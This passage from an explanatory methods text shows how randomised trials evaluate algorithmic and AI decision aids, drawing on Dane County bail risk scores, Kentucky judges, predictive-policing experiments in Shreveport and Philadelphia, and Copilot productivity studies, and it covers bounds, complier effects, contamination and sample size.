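False negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, so the error rate fell by about 1.7 points (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The error rate itself remains unknown. It fell from 30% to 28% if 60% of arrested people are safe, or from 40% to 38% if 70% are. The method works because the difference is the same in both cases.

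Scoring each case +1 for a false negative, −1 for a true negative and 0 for cash bail makes the change in the error rate equal to the difference between the two groups' average scores. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference in averages then gives 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +5.5 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use slightly updated data and adjust for people's characteristics, and they also find no significant change. They describe the error rate as unchanged and their estimates as relatively precise. The result of the simple calculation is better described as uncertain than unchanged, since the printout might have prevented one wrong decision in every eleven cases or caused one in every eighteen.

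Under Wisconsin law, a bail amount is meant to ensure that the person returns to court, not to prevent crime, so scoring the commissioner on new arrests judges him by an aim that the law doesn't give to bail. The same calculation can be done for missed court dates. In the control group, 218 released people missed court and 487 didn't, compared with 221 and 484 in the printout group. The error rate is 0.8 points higher with the printout, again with a margin of about 7 points. A small improvement on one outcome and a small deterioration on the other is what we would expect from chance.

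### What the calculation takes for granted

The algebra holds only if the printout affects people's behaviour through the bail decision alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, meaning that the arrested person doesn't know whether the commissioner saw a recommendation. Greiner and colleagues' account of the hearings makes this look doubtful. The commissioner usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, with the arrested person in the room. If he forgot, a staff member often brought it up.

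The printout could also affect the outcome through supervision. When the commissioner referred someone for supervision, the county's pretrial office normally followed the printout's recommended level in even-numbered cases and used its own judgement in odd-numbered ones. Two people with identical signature bonds could therefore have had different check-in schedules because of the printout. If closer supervision prevents some new arrests, "safe on a signature bond" no longer means the same thing in both groups, and the first equation fails. Nobody knows how big this problem is, but it is probably small if supervision has as little effect as bail seems to have.

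Cases must not influence one another either. To make this more plausible, the analyses include only each person's first hearing in the study, so the commissioner could not remember someone's scores from an earlier printout. But he could still learn from the printouts in general, and Hanson thought he was getting better at guessing the scores in cases without one. Such spillover between groups would make the PSA look less useful than it was. The same could happen in any study where one person works both with and without an AI and learns its patterns.

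A deeper limitation is that the definition of a correct decision includes cash bail for anyone who would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, even if they would also have had one on cash bail. If cash bail would prevent a new arrest for only 5% of people, most of these "correct" decisions prevented nothing. In an earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues try to separate people who would have a new arrest only without cash bail from those who would have one regardless. That is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions, because nobody ever sees the same person under both decisions.

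### Would the algorithm do better alone?

The PSA did not decide bail for any group in the trial. But staff calculated its recommendation in every case, even when the commissioner never saw it, so researchers know what each decision would have been if the recommendation had been followed. The control group divides as follows.

| Control group | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
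|---|---|---|
| Commissioner gave signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner gave cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Replacing the commissioner with the PSA would change only the decisions for the 195 and the 89. The 195 were released on signature bonds, so their outcomes are on record, and each one without a new arrest would become a false positive. No one knows what the 89 would have done on signature bonds. The PSA would remove at most 89 false positives, and only if all of them would have avoided a new arrest.

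The PSA alone must therefore produce more false positives than the commissioner unless at least 106 of the 195 (54%) had a new arrest. Among everyone who got a signature bond, 30% did. Suppose the true figure for the 195 was 40%, or 78 people. The PSA would then add 117 false positives and remove between 0 and 89, for a net increase of 28 to 117, or roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. Statisticians call such limits *bounds*. They are less precise than a single estimate, but they don't rely on guesses about the 89.

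Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate tighter bounds by using data from both groups, along with people's characteristics. They find that the PSA alone would be harsher than the commissioner, producing significantly more false positives with no clear reduction in false negatives (people released who go on to have a new arrest). This pattern was clearest for non-white and male arrestees, while the results for white and female arrestees were ambiguous.

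Whether harsher decisions are worse depends on how much each kind of error matters. In the 40% example, the best case for the PSA is that all of the 89 were safe. It would then avoid 78 false negatives but add 28 false positives. A county that considers a needless cash bail more than 2.8 times (78/28) as bad as a release followed by a new arrest should prefer the commissioner even in this best case. With the real data, and allowing for chance, the threshold is 1.78. In the preprint it is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. They did not show the PSA alone to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

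The same approach works for any algorithm that can produce a decision from the stored case records, including one that didn't exist during the trial. For example, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to act as a Dane County judge. It also produced more false positives than the commissioner, overall and in every subgroup.

This is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3 is much less capable than they are, and it lacked the police account and the lawyers' remarks that the commissioner had. It was also told to give its decision before its explanation, so it couldn't reason its way to an answer. The test is still useful because anyone with the data could repeat it on a 2026 model without running another trial.

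The bounds are wide when an algorithm would often release people whom the commissioner did not, because nobody has seen what those people would have done if released. A harsh algorithm is therefore easier to evaluate than a lenient one, which is a drawback for a county that hopes to use an algorithm to release more people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of cases in which the commissioner would benefit from seeing the recommendation. For new arrests, their rule would show it only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. This rule would lower the error rate by only about one point compared with never showing the recommendation.

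### Measuring the decision, the outcome and the link between them

Release rates in Dane County were almost identical in the two groups, and so were rates of new arrest. These rates alone could not show whether the commissioner was releasing the right people, so researchers also had to know which outcome followed which decision. A study of AI assistance likewise needs to record what people decided and what happened afterwards, and to link the two in each case.

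Selective labels would also be a problem in a hospital that gives its triage nurses an AI system to help them decide whom to admit and whom to send home. If an admitted patient recovers, nobody can tell whether they would have been fine at home. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns patients to nurses with or without the AI, with the following hypothetical results.

| Per 1,000 patients | Nurses alone | Nurses with AI |
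|---|---|---|
| Sent home, became seriously ill | 40 | 20 |
| Sent home, stayed well | 660 | 630 |
| Admitted | 300 | 350 |

The AI group had 50 more admissions, and so a larger bill, but half as many patients became seriously ill at home. Either result alone is incomplete, and a doctor who saw only the second would want the AI in every hospital. Together they show who the extra admissions were. The number of patients who would stay well at home should be the same in both groups, so the 30 missing from the second row must have been admitted. Of the 50 extra patients admitted, 20 needed a bed and 30 didn't.

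The AI prevented 20 serious illnesses at home and caused 30 unnecessary nights in hospital. That is a net increase of 10 errors, but hardly anyone would treat the two kinds as equally bad. If an unnecessary night in hospital is a tenth as bad as a serious illness at home, the AI prevented harm equivalent to 20 such illnesses and caused harm equivalent to 3. The hospital should choose that weight before it sees the results, since afterwards it could easily pick one that gives the answer it prefers.

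The hospital study would also need the same assumptions, including that the AI affects patients' health only through the admission decision. That could be false if the AI also writes the advice patients take home, because the advice could help them notice warning signs and come back sooner. The supervision levels may have caused a similar problem in Dane County. The hospital could avoid this by giving everyone the same standard advice during the study. It should also run the AI in the background for patients in the control group and store its recommendations without showing them to the nurses. This costs very little, and researchers would need those recommendations to put bounds on how the AI would have done by itself.

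## When people do not use the AI as assigned

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effect, and The Intercept (2020) reported her figures. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

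An evaluation that stopped after a few months would have found more than twice the effect that remained in 2016. People can change how much they use an AI system, so a study has to measure use as well as outcomes.

### What judges do with a score

Part of Kentucky's early increase had little to do with prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that judges could already see each person's risk level before June 2011. The new policy added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. High-risk cases got no such recommendation, so Albright used them as the comparison group:

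effect of the policy = change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases − change in decisions for high-risk cases

By this calculation, the policy increased decisions without money bail by 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases. But it also required judges to look at the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases, based on how sharply their decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk. After adjusting for this, the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

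The clearest evidence comes from people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges learn almost nothing new from these people's scores, yet the share of decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if someone commits a crime after release, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation instead of the judge. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, and they end in 2013, so they can't show how long the effect lasted.

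Small changes in how an AI tool presents its advice can change what people do with it. Results from a trial of an AI that recommends that nurses admit a patient may not apply to the same AI when it shows only a probability.

Judges also differ from one another. Virginia's sentencing tool was known as a national model, but *Judging Risk*, a study of the state's sentencing data, found that judges' use of it varied widely. In a survey for the same study, judges were divided on whether they wanted such tools. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

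Observers also can't easily tell whether a judge used a score. A judge may mention a score that made no difference, or agree with a recommendation to do what they had already planned. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions usually matched the recommendation even when he hadn't seen it.

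### Are overrides mistakes?

Even if an algorithm predicts better than a judge, an override may still be right, because the judge may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as that the defendant has just found a place in a drug treatment programme. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether overrides helped or hurt in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, one of the first places in the country to give judges a pretrial risk score.

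The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they had the algorithm release 80% too, starting with the lowest risk scores. This stops a judge from looking more accurate just by jailing more people. For people whom the algorithm would release but the judge had jailed, they estimated misconduct by extrapolating from other judges, which they could do because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

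Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. In these overrides, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not identify its most accurate judges by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the more accurate ones to mental health, substance abuse and money. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious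 violent crime while on release.

These results reflect poorly on most of the judges, but they don't mean that the algorithm failed to help them. The study didn't measure uplift, because every judge in the comparison had the algorithm's advice. A judge who overrides some good recommendations may still be more accurate than the same judge would be with no recommendations.

The results also seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone would have been harsher than the commissioner with no clear benefit, but both findings can be true. The tools were different, the commissioner could easily have been as good as the best 10% of judges elsewhere, and the Dane County scores may have been unusually weak.

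The measures differed too. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, including the county's choice of how high a score should lead to cash bail. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge. The same tool can do worse than judges on the first measure and better on the second, as in this invented example of 100 defendants, 22 of whom would commit misconduct if released.

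| Who decides | Released | Misconduct after release | Jailed but would have behaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Algorithm, official cut-off | 60 | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Algorithm, judge's release rate | 80 | 14 | 12 | 26 |

This algorithm ranks people by risk better than the judge does, but its official cut-off is too strict, so a court that followed every recommendation would make more errors than the judge does now. Changing the cut-off would fix this, but readers couldn't tell that from a study that reported only one of the two comparisons.

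### The Shreveport trial

Judges at least received the advice that researchers wanted to test. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) describes an experiment in Louisiana in which police officers in some districts were hardly receiving the planned treatment by the end.

The police department divided districts into squares 400 feet across and used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a property crime in each square over the next month. The map showed squares with a chance of 40–60% in orange and those above 60% in red. Within groups of similar districts, three districts were randomly assigned to receive these maps and three others to receive ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime to patrol the places on their maps. Ideally, the two groups would have differed only in their maps.

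Commanders were supposed to meet every month and agree on what officers should do in the marked squares. The meetings never happened, so the two commands in the treatment group made up their own strategies. One, which covered two districts, sent out pairs of officers who didn't have to answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations, checked their records and asked about local burglaries. The other command sent officers out alone, let them respond to calls, and concentrated on truancy and drugs.

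Officers in the treatment districts worked about 1,200 hours a month on the programme from June to August 2012, but about 400 a month from September to December. Some officers were on leave, ill or injured. In one district, officers preferred other overtime work, and too few cars had air conditioning for the Louisiana summer. Meanwhile, the control districts increased their own special patrols in November and December to deal with thefts of Christmas presents.

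Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per treatment district and 24 per control district compared with the same seven months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 120 fewer crimes to 90 more. Treatment districts had averaged 357 crimes in those months of 2011, so the trial couldn't distinguish a very successful programme from a harmful one.

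The part of the trial that went to plan gives only tentative evidence that the patrols reduced crime. In the first four months, the command with the more intensive patrols had 35% less property crime than its matched control districts, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers chose those months after seeing how the patrol hours fell, and they treat the result as exploratory. Crime in the treatment districts also kept falling in September and October, even though monthly patrol hours had dropped from around 800 to just over 300. And crime in the treatment and control groups had diverged by as much several times in the five years before the trial.

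The trial provides very little evidence about whether predictive maps work. It provides somewhat more about what happens when district commanders are given maps and overtime money with little follow-up, which is how many organisations introduce new software. Some officers said they already knew where the hot spots were. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, lists several lessons for later trials. Both groups should patrol in the same way and with the same effort, and researchers should check that the patrols happen and whether the two kinds of map send officers to different places. Researchers could compare the maps before the trial starts, at almost no cost.

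### From the effect of access to the effect of use

The intention-to-treat effect includes everyone who ignored the AI, but sometimes we want to know the AI's effect on those who used it. We can estimate this under certain assumptions, without comparing users to non-users.

Suppose a company randomly assigns half of its staff to an AI system. In the AI group, 60% use it. In the control group, 10% get hold of it anyway. There are then three types of worker:

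- *Compliers* use the AI if assigned it and don't use it otherwise.
- *Never-users* don't use it in either group.
- *Always-users* use it in either group.

The table gives invented figures for each type. A researcher couldn't observe most of them, because a non-user in the control group could be either a complier or a never-user.

| Type | Share of staff | Tasks per month if in the control group | Tasks per month if in the AI group |
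|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 50% | 18 | 20 |
| Never-users | 40% | 23 | 23 |
| Always-users | 10% | 18 | 18 |
| **Average** | | **20** | **21** |

The assignment changes nothing for never-users and always-users, so the whole difference between the groups comes from compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × complier effect

The share of compliers is easy to find. Compliers and always-users take up the AI in the AI group (60%), but only always-users do so in the control group (10%). Subtracting one from the other leaves the compliers (50%). Therefore,

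complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (take-up in AI group − take-up in control group)

Here the intention-to-treat effect is one task, or 5% of the control group's average. Dividing by 0.5 gives a complier effect of two tasks, or 10%. (Both percentages are relative to the average of 20 tasks. Compliers alone go from 18 tasks to 20, which is an 11% increase.)

Dropping the people in the AI group who never used the AI, then comparing the rest with the control group, can bias the result because it removes never-users from only one group. In this example, the never-users are the company's best workers. The remaining AI users average 19.7 tasks and the control group averages 20, so the AI appears to make people slightly less productive, even though it slowed nobody down. If never-users finished only 15 tasks a month, the same comparison would show a gain of 2.9 tasks, nearly 50% too high.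 A researcher who doesn't know how never-users would have performed can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Where the division goes wrong

Dividing by the difference in take-up is reliable only if the assignment affects results solely through use of the AI. AI studies often break this rule. A company might give the AI group an encouraging email from the boss, or a training day that also teaches better work habits. Suppose the training adds 0.4 tasks a month for everyone in the AI group, whether or not they use the AI. The intention-to-treat effect then rises from 1 to 1.4 tasks, and the estimated complier effect from 2 to 2.8. The error doubles because the formula attributes the whole group's gain from training to the half who are compliers. Giving both groups the general part of the training would avoid this error.

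Colleagues' use of the AI can cause a similar problem. A never-user who sits beside a keen AI user may get cleaner drafts to work from, so the AI affects the never-user too. If control participants also benefit from their colleagues' AI, the groups become more alike and the error goes in the other direction.

The formula also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages. For example, an employee who privately uses a chatbot at home might stop using AI altogether if the company assigns them an official AI and says that it will record every prompt. Statisticians call such people *defiers*, and even a small number can distort the result if the AI affects them very differently from compliers.

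The two groups may also use different AIs. Always-users in the control group might use a free chatbot, while those in the AI group use the company's better one. Assignment to the AI group would then improve always-users' results too, and the formula would wrongly count that improvement as part of the effect on compliers.

The amount of use also varies. One person might ask the AI a single question during the whole study while another works with it all day. If a study counts both as users, the complier effect is an average over the mix of habits people had during the study. Recording hours or prompts helps describe that mix, but comparing heavy users with light users brings back the problem of self-selection, because people choose how much to use the AI.

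### GitHub Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) used this method to study GitHub Copilot in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Three companies had randomised access to it among almost 5,000 software developers. The 2022–2023 version was an advanced autocomplete that suggested code as a person typed, so the results don't apply to current AI agents that can write and test a program themselves.

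The main outcome was the number of *pull requests*, which are batches of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The complier effects below are percentages of the control group's average before the experiment.

| Company | Dates of experiment | Developers | Complier effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 – April 2023 | 1,746 | 27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July – December 2023 | 320 | 17.9% | 18.7 |
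| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | September – October 2023 | 3,054 | 54.0% | 42.6 |
| **Combined** | | | **26.1%** | **10.3** |

At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. The company sent two reminders the following February, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. Several months of the trial therefore compared two groups who were mostly working without Copilot. In April, the company ended the experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams, and take-up levelled off at just over 60%. The tool was free and built into software the developers already used, but 30–40% of them across the three companies never tried it.

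Low take-up can make the estimated effect of being assigned an AI much smaller than the estimated effect of using it. In the first 29 weeks of Microsoft's experiment, before the control group got access, being assigned to Copilot increased pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8. The complier effect was 22.2%, with a standard error of 22.0. These figures imply an average gap in take-up of only about 18 percentage points, since 3.9 ÷ 0.18 is roughly 22. Dividing by that gap made both the estimate and its standard error nearly six times larger, so both estimates are about one standard error from zero.

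To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks with a wide gap in take-up. They also kept using data from after the control group gained access, when the group that started earlier still had higher take-up. These choices, which produced the estimates in the table, are reasonable. But if Copilot improved over time, or people got better at using it, the weighting affects which period's effect the study measures.

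The combined estimate of 26% has a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's result has nearly two-thirds of the weight, so the estimate depends mainly on one trial, with some support from the other two. Two of the six authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that experiment lowers the combined effect to 21%.

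Cui and colleagues also compared developers who had started using Copilot with those who hadn't, regardless of assignment. This analysis adjusted for each developer's usual output, so it was much better than simply dropping non-users. Its estimates still differed from the experimental ones, at 8% rather than 27% for Microsoft and 53% rather than 18% for Accenture. Chance could explain a good part of both gaps, but a company with only its usage records couldn't tell whether its estimate was too high or too low.

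The compliers may also have differed from the average developer. Cui and colleagues suggest that they might have been junior developers who still read all their emails and had more to gain, which would make the complier effect larger than the effect on the average developer. Or they might have been people who wrote little code and had less to gain. Because the study counted anyone who had tried Copilot as a user from then on, its 26% estimate includes people who soon stopped using it.

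### When the control group uses AI too

Few people in Microsoft's control group could get Copilot in 2022. Today, control participants can get AI help with just a phone. They might also find an AI button in their word processor, ask a friend to run a prompt, or get an AI answer from a search engine. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere.

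Suppose an AI raises the chance of completing a task by 20 percentage points for anyone who uses it, and 90% of the AI group use it. If control participants use an equally good AI, the difference between the groups shrinks as follows.

| Share of control group using AI | Intention-to-treat effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 points |
| 10% | 16 points |
| 30% | 12 points |
| 50% | 8 points |

In a productivity study, this kind of error is at least cautious, because the company will underestimate what it gains from the AI. But in a study of whether an AI helps novices to make a weapon, cheating in the control group would make a dangerous model look safer.

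The complier formula can correct for contamination only if the researcher knows how much there was. In the third row, the correct calculation is 12 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), which gives the true effect of 20 points. If the researcher misses two-thirds of the control participants who used the AI, they will put control take-up at 10% and calculate 12 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 15 points.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several remedies. Researchers can block AI websites on the study's network or hand out restricted laptops. They can log what participants do and keep the two groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places. After the study, they can hold an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty.

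A restricted laptop doesn't stop participants from using their own phones, and logs cover only the devices that the researcher controls. Blocking much of the web also makes ordinary work harder, so the AI group should get the same restricted laptop, with access to the AI as the only difference. Otherwise the study will measure the effect of the AI plus the effect of a less restricted computer. An amnesty can reveal AI use on private phones, but it depends on people telling the truth. It probably works best if participants know in advance that their answer can't affect their pay.

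Some interviewees favoured removing people who broke the rules, or using the amnesty to exclude their data. Both options have the same flaw as dropping non-users. If the weakest control participants cheat because they're stuck, removing them raises the control group's average and makes the AI look less useful, while removing the most resourceful participants has the opposite effect. A better approach is to leave everyone in their assigned group and count the admitted cheating as take-up in the formula.

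Paying a bonus for success makes participants try harder, as someone with a real goal would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Without a bonus, participants may follow the rules because they don't much care how well they do. One compromise is to pay a bonus for success and a separate, larger one for using only the assigned tools, at least where the researcher can check.

Longer studies are more exposed to these problems. It is easy to supervise people in a room for three hours, but over three months in an office they will talk, share tips and borrow accounts. Something similar could have happened in Shreveport, where treatment districts short of staff borrowed officers from elsewhere, who may have taken ideas back with them. Some software developers now refuse to join studies that might make them work without AI, so the people who agree to be in the control group may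 be unusual.

### Matching the estimate to the decision

A company considering AI licences for its staff needs the intention-to-treat effect, because it will also pay for the people who never log in. If it pays only for actual use, the complier effect is closer to what it needs.

Take-up during a trial can be a poor guide to later use. Cui and colleagues warn managers against forecasting from it because 76% of the original Copilot group had tried the tool by January 2024, nine months after Microsoft's experiment ended. Use can also decline, as it did in Kentucky. Microsoft's experiment didn't test whether people who needed a year to try Copilot would benefit as much as those who signed up after an email. A manager who multiplies the 26% complier effect by 0.76, and so predicts an increase of about 20% across the whole staff, is assuming that they would.

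Courts, by contrast, can decide how freely judges may override a recommendation. An intention-to-treat effect from a court where overrides are easy doesn't show what would happen in a court that required a written reason for each one, because that is a separate policy and needs its own trial.

For dangerous capabilities, the intention-to-treat effect can badly understate how much the AI would help someone who seriously wants to cause harm. If 40% of the novices in a study ignore the AI because they find it annoying, the average still includes their results, but such a person is unlikely to give up so easily. The complier effect is more relevant, although it describes volunteers who were willing to use the AI for one paid afternoon, and a determined person could spend months learning to use it well.

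## Choosing whom to randomise and how many

A company that wants to test an AI system can randomise tasks, people, teams or whole offices. Smaller units usually give a more precise estimate because there are more of them, but larger units make it harder for the AI's effects to spread from the group that has it to the group that doesn't.

| Unit | Example | Typical number of units | How effects can spread |
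|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A programmer may use the AI on half of her tasks | Thousands | She learns something from the AI and uses it on the other half |
| Person | Half of the staff get the AI | Hundreds | Colleagues share tips and finished work |
| Team | Half of the teams get the AI | Dozens | People change teams or copy other teams |
| Office | Half of the offices get the AI | A handful | Very little spreads, but the offices may differ in other ways |

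Dane County assigned individual cases and Los Angeles assigned days. Philadelphia assigned entire police districts for three months at a time, which left only five districts in each group.

### The Philadelphia experiment

Ratcliffe and colleagues wanted to know what police officers should do with a crime forecast once they have one. They used 20 of Philadelphia's 22 police districts, leaving out the airport and the district with the least crime. They ranked the 20 by income, racial make-up and the seriousness of past crime, then split the ranking into five blocks of four similar districts. Within each block, a random draw gave one district to each condition:

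- *Awareness*: officers heard at roll call where the predicted areas were, and went there when they could.
- *Marked car*: officers got the same briefing, and one marked police car patrolled the predicted areas and did little else.
- *Unmarked car*: this was the same, but with an unmarked car and often plain clothes.
- *Control*: officers worked as usual, without access to the software.

Each day, the HunchLab software picked three block-sized cells in each district. The property crime phase ran from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. in the summer of 2015. The violent crime phase ran from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. the following winter, after a new random draw. The police needed the gap between the phases to prepare for a visit by Pope Francis.

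The marked-car districts had both a forecast and a dedicated car, while the control districts had neither, so the trial can't show how much of any benefit came from the forecast. A car sent to last month's worst streets might have done as well. The researchers say that testing the software was not their main goal.

Observers joined 101 patrols and found that officers couldn't stay inside such small cells, partly because of one-way streets. The researchers had planned to count crimes in only the three cells, but they added all the neighbouring cells to match where the cars went. This was sensible, though it's best to settle such choices before a trial begins.

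| Condition | Property crime compared with control | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | +11% | +56% |
| Marked car | −31% | +24% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | +4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the effect of marked cars on property crime runs from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. The percentages are based on very small counts. Even with neighbouring cells included, the five control districts had 68 property crimes in the measured areas over the whole phase, and 24 violent crimes in the later phase.

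Ratcliffe's online summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2024), translates the 31% into about three fewer crimes per district in three months. A car that patrols eight hours a day for three months is out for about 720 hours, so each prevented crime took roughly 240 hours of patrol. Even if the 31% is exactly right, a police chief might reasonably decide to use the car for something else.

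### Why the authors and the Justice Department disagree

The authors describe the property crime result as "among the first positive robust empirical findings" on how to police predicted areas. "Robust" is a stretch for an interval that wide, but they do have a reason to lean towards a benefit. Their statistical model puts the probability that marked cars reduced property crime at about 79%. (This is 1 minus the reported p-value of 0.208. The article calls that value two-tailed, but it matches a single tail of the published estimate.)

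CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, came to a very different conclusion. It originally labelled the Philadelphia programme "No Effects" and now labels it "Ineffective", which it defines as "unlikely to result in the intended outcome(s)". The National Institute of Justice, which runs the site, also paid for the trial.

The profile attributes the rating to mixed results. It reports a statistically significant 46% fall in property crime with marked cars, no significant change in property crime with the other two patrols, and significant increases in violent crime in two of the three conditions. But the article reports none of these changes as significant, and its 46% figure is for the eight hours after the patrols ended. CrimeSolutions therefore treated the benefit of marked cars as larger and more certain than the article reports, and still gave the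 programme its lowest rating.

The rating rules make this kind of verdict likely. According to CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025*, a rigorous study with no significant effects counts as evidence that a programme is ineffective, and only studies with seriously flawed designs count as inconclusive. Reviewers score sample size as part of the design, but five districts per condition was evidently enough to pass. Reviewers can therefore rate a programme that works as ineffective because its trial, though careful, was too small to detect the effect.

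Other researchers have run into the same problem. The Trace (2021) reported that CrimeSolutions rated a Chicago summer jobs programme "no effects" even though participants had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime than the control group. The economist Jennifer Doleac suggested a label such as "more research needed" for mixed or insufficient evidence. In 2024, CrimeSolutions acknowledged that mixed outcomes were the most significant issue in its review of the site, and it has since begun rating each outcome separately. This would separate property crime from violent crime in Philadelphia, but someone would still have to choose a label for "between 73% less and 78% more", and the obvious choice is "inconclusive".

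### Did the crime just move?

A burglar who sees a patrol car may try the next street instead. This *displacement* can make a useless programme look effective. Suppose two neighbouring streets would each have 100 burglaries a year. Police patrol one of them, and 10 burglaries move to the other. The patrolled street now has 90 and the comparison street 110, so a study comparing them would find 20 fewer burglaries on the patrolled street, although the total is still 200.

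Displacement happens in offices too. If an AI helps half of a company's programmers write more code, the other half may have to review it. The AI group's output then rises while the control group's falls, so the difference between them overstates the company's gain. If the AI group shares tips with the control group, the difference understates the benefit.

The best evidence on displacement comes from a much larger trial in Bogotá, Colombia. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but some of it, especially property crime, seemed to move to neighbouring ones. According to the 2019 working paper, the intervals rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%.

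The Philadelphia researchers looked for displacement by counting property crime across whole districts. It was 3–8% lower in the marked-car districts than in the control districts, so crime doesn't seem to have simply moved a few streets away. Property crime was also lower in the eight hours after the patrols, though not significantly, so it doesn't seem to have been delayed until they left either.

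However, the district-wide drop is suspiciously large. Control districts averaged 98 property crimes during patrol hours, so three prevented crimes would be about 3% of those, and a smaller share of the whole day's total. Either the patrols also deterred crime on streets they weren't watching, or the five marked-car districts had less crime that summer by chance.

### How many people a study needs

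The *power* of a study is the chance that it will find a statistically significant effect if there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the AI and p₁ is the rate with it. The 2.8 is 1.96, for the 95% interval, plus 0.84, for 80% power.

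If 5% of novices can complete a task without AI and we want to detect an increase to 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 430 people per group. An increase from 5% to 15% needs only about 140 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. For comparison, a 2026 trial of novices in a real biology laboratory had 153 participants in total.

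Rare outcomes need enormous studies. An increase from 0.5% to 1% is also a doubling, but detecting it takes about 4,700 people per group.

The formula can also be used to find a study's *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect it would probably detect with a given number of people. If the budget allows for 100 people per group, the smallest detectable increase from 5% is about 12 percentage points. If nobody expects an effect that large, it would be better to change the design or save the money.

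### Why teammates count for less

The formula assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. Imagine that a company assigns the AI to whole teams. On Monday, one member finds a prompt that works brilliantly, and by Friday the entire team is using it. Their results rise together, so ten teammates tell us less about the AI than ten strangers would. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

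design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each team, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If ρ is 0, teammates' results are no more alike than those of people on different teams, and if it is 1, everyone on a team gets the same result. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the study needs about 820 people per group instead of 430.

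Assigning the AI to individuals avoids this penalty but lets tips reach the control group. If these tips gave control participants 30% of the AI's benefit, their success rate would rise from 5% to 6.5%. The study would then need about 970 people per group, and it would still estimate an effect of 3.5 percentage points instead of 5. If the tips gave only 5% of the benefit, about 490 people per group would be enough and the bias would be trivial. The choice therefore depends on how much participants talk to each other, which a small pilot can help estimate.

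The analysis has to match the unit the researcher randomises. Someone who randomises 20 teams but analyses their 200 members as if they were independent will get a confidence interval that is too narrow. The current CrimeSolutions scoring form requires an adjustment for this.

### Rare crimes in small places

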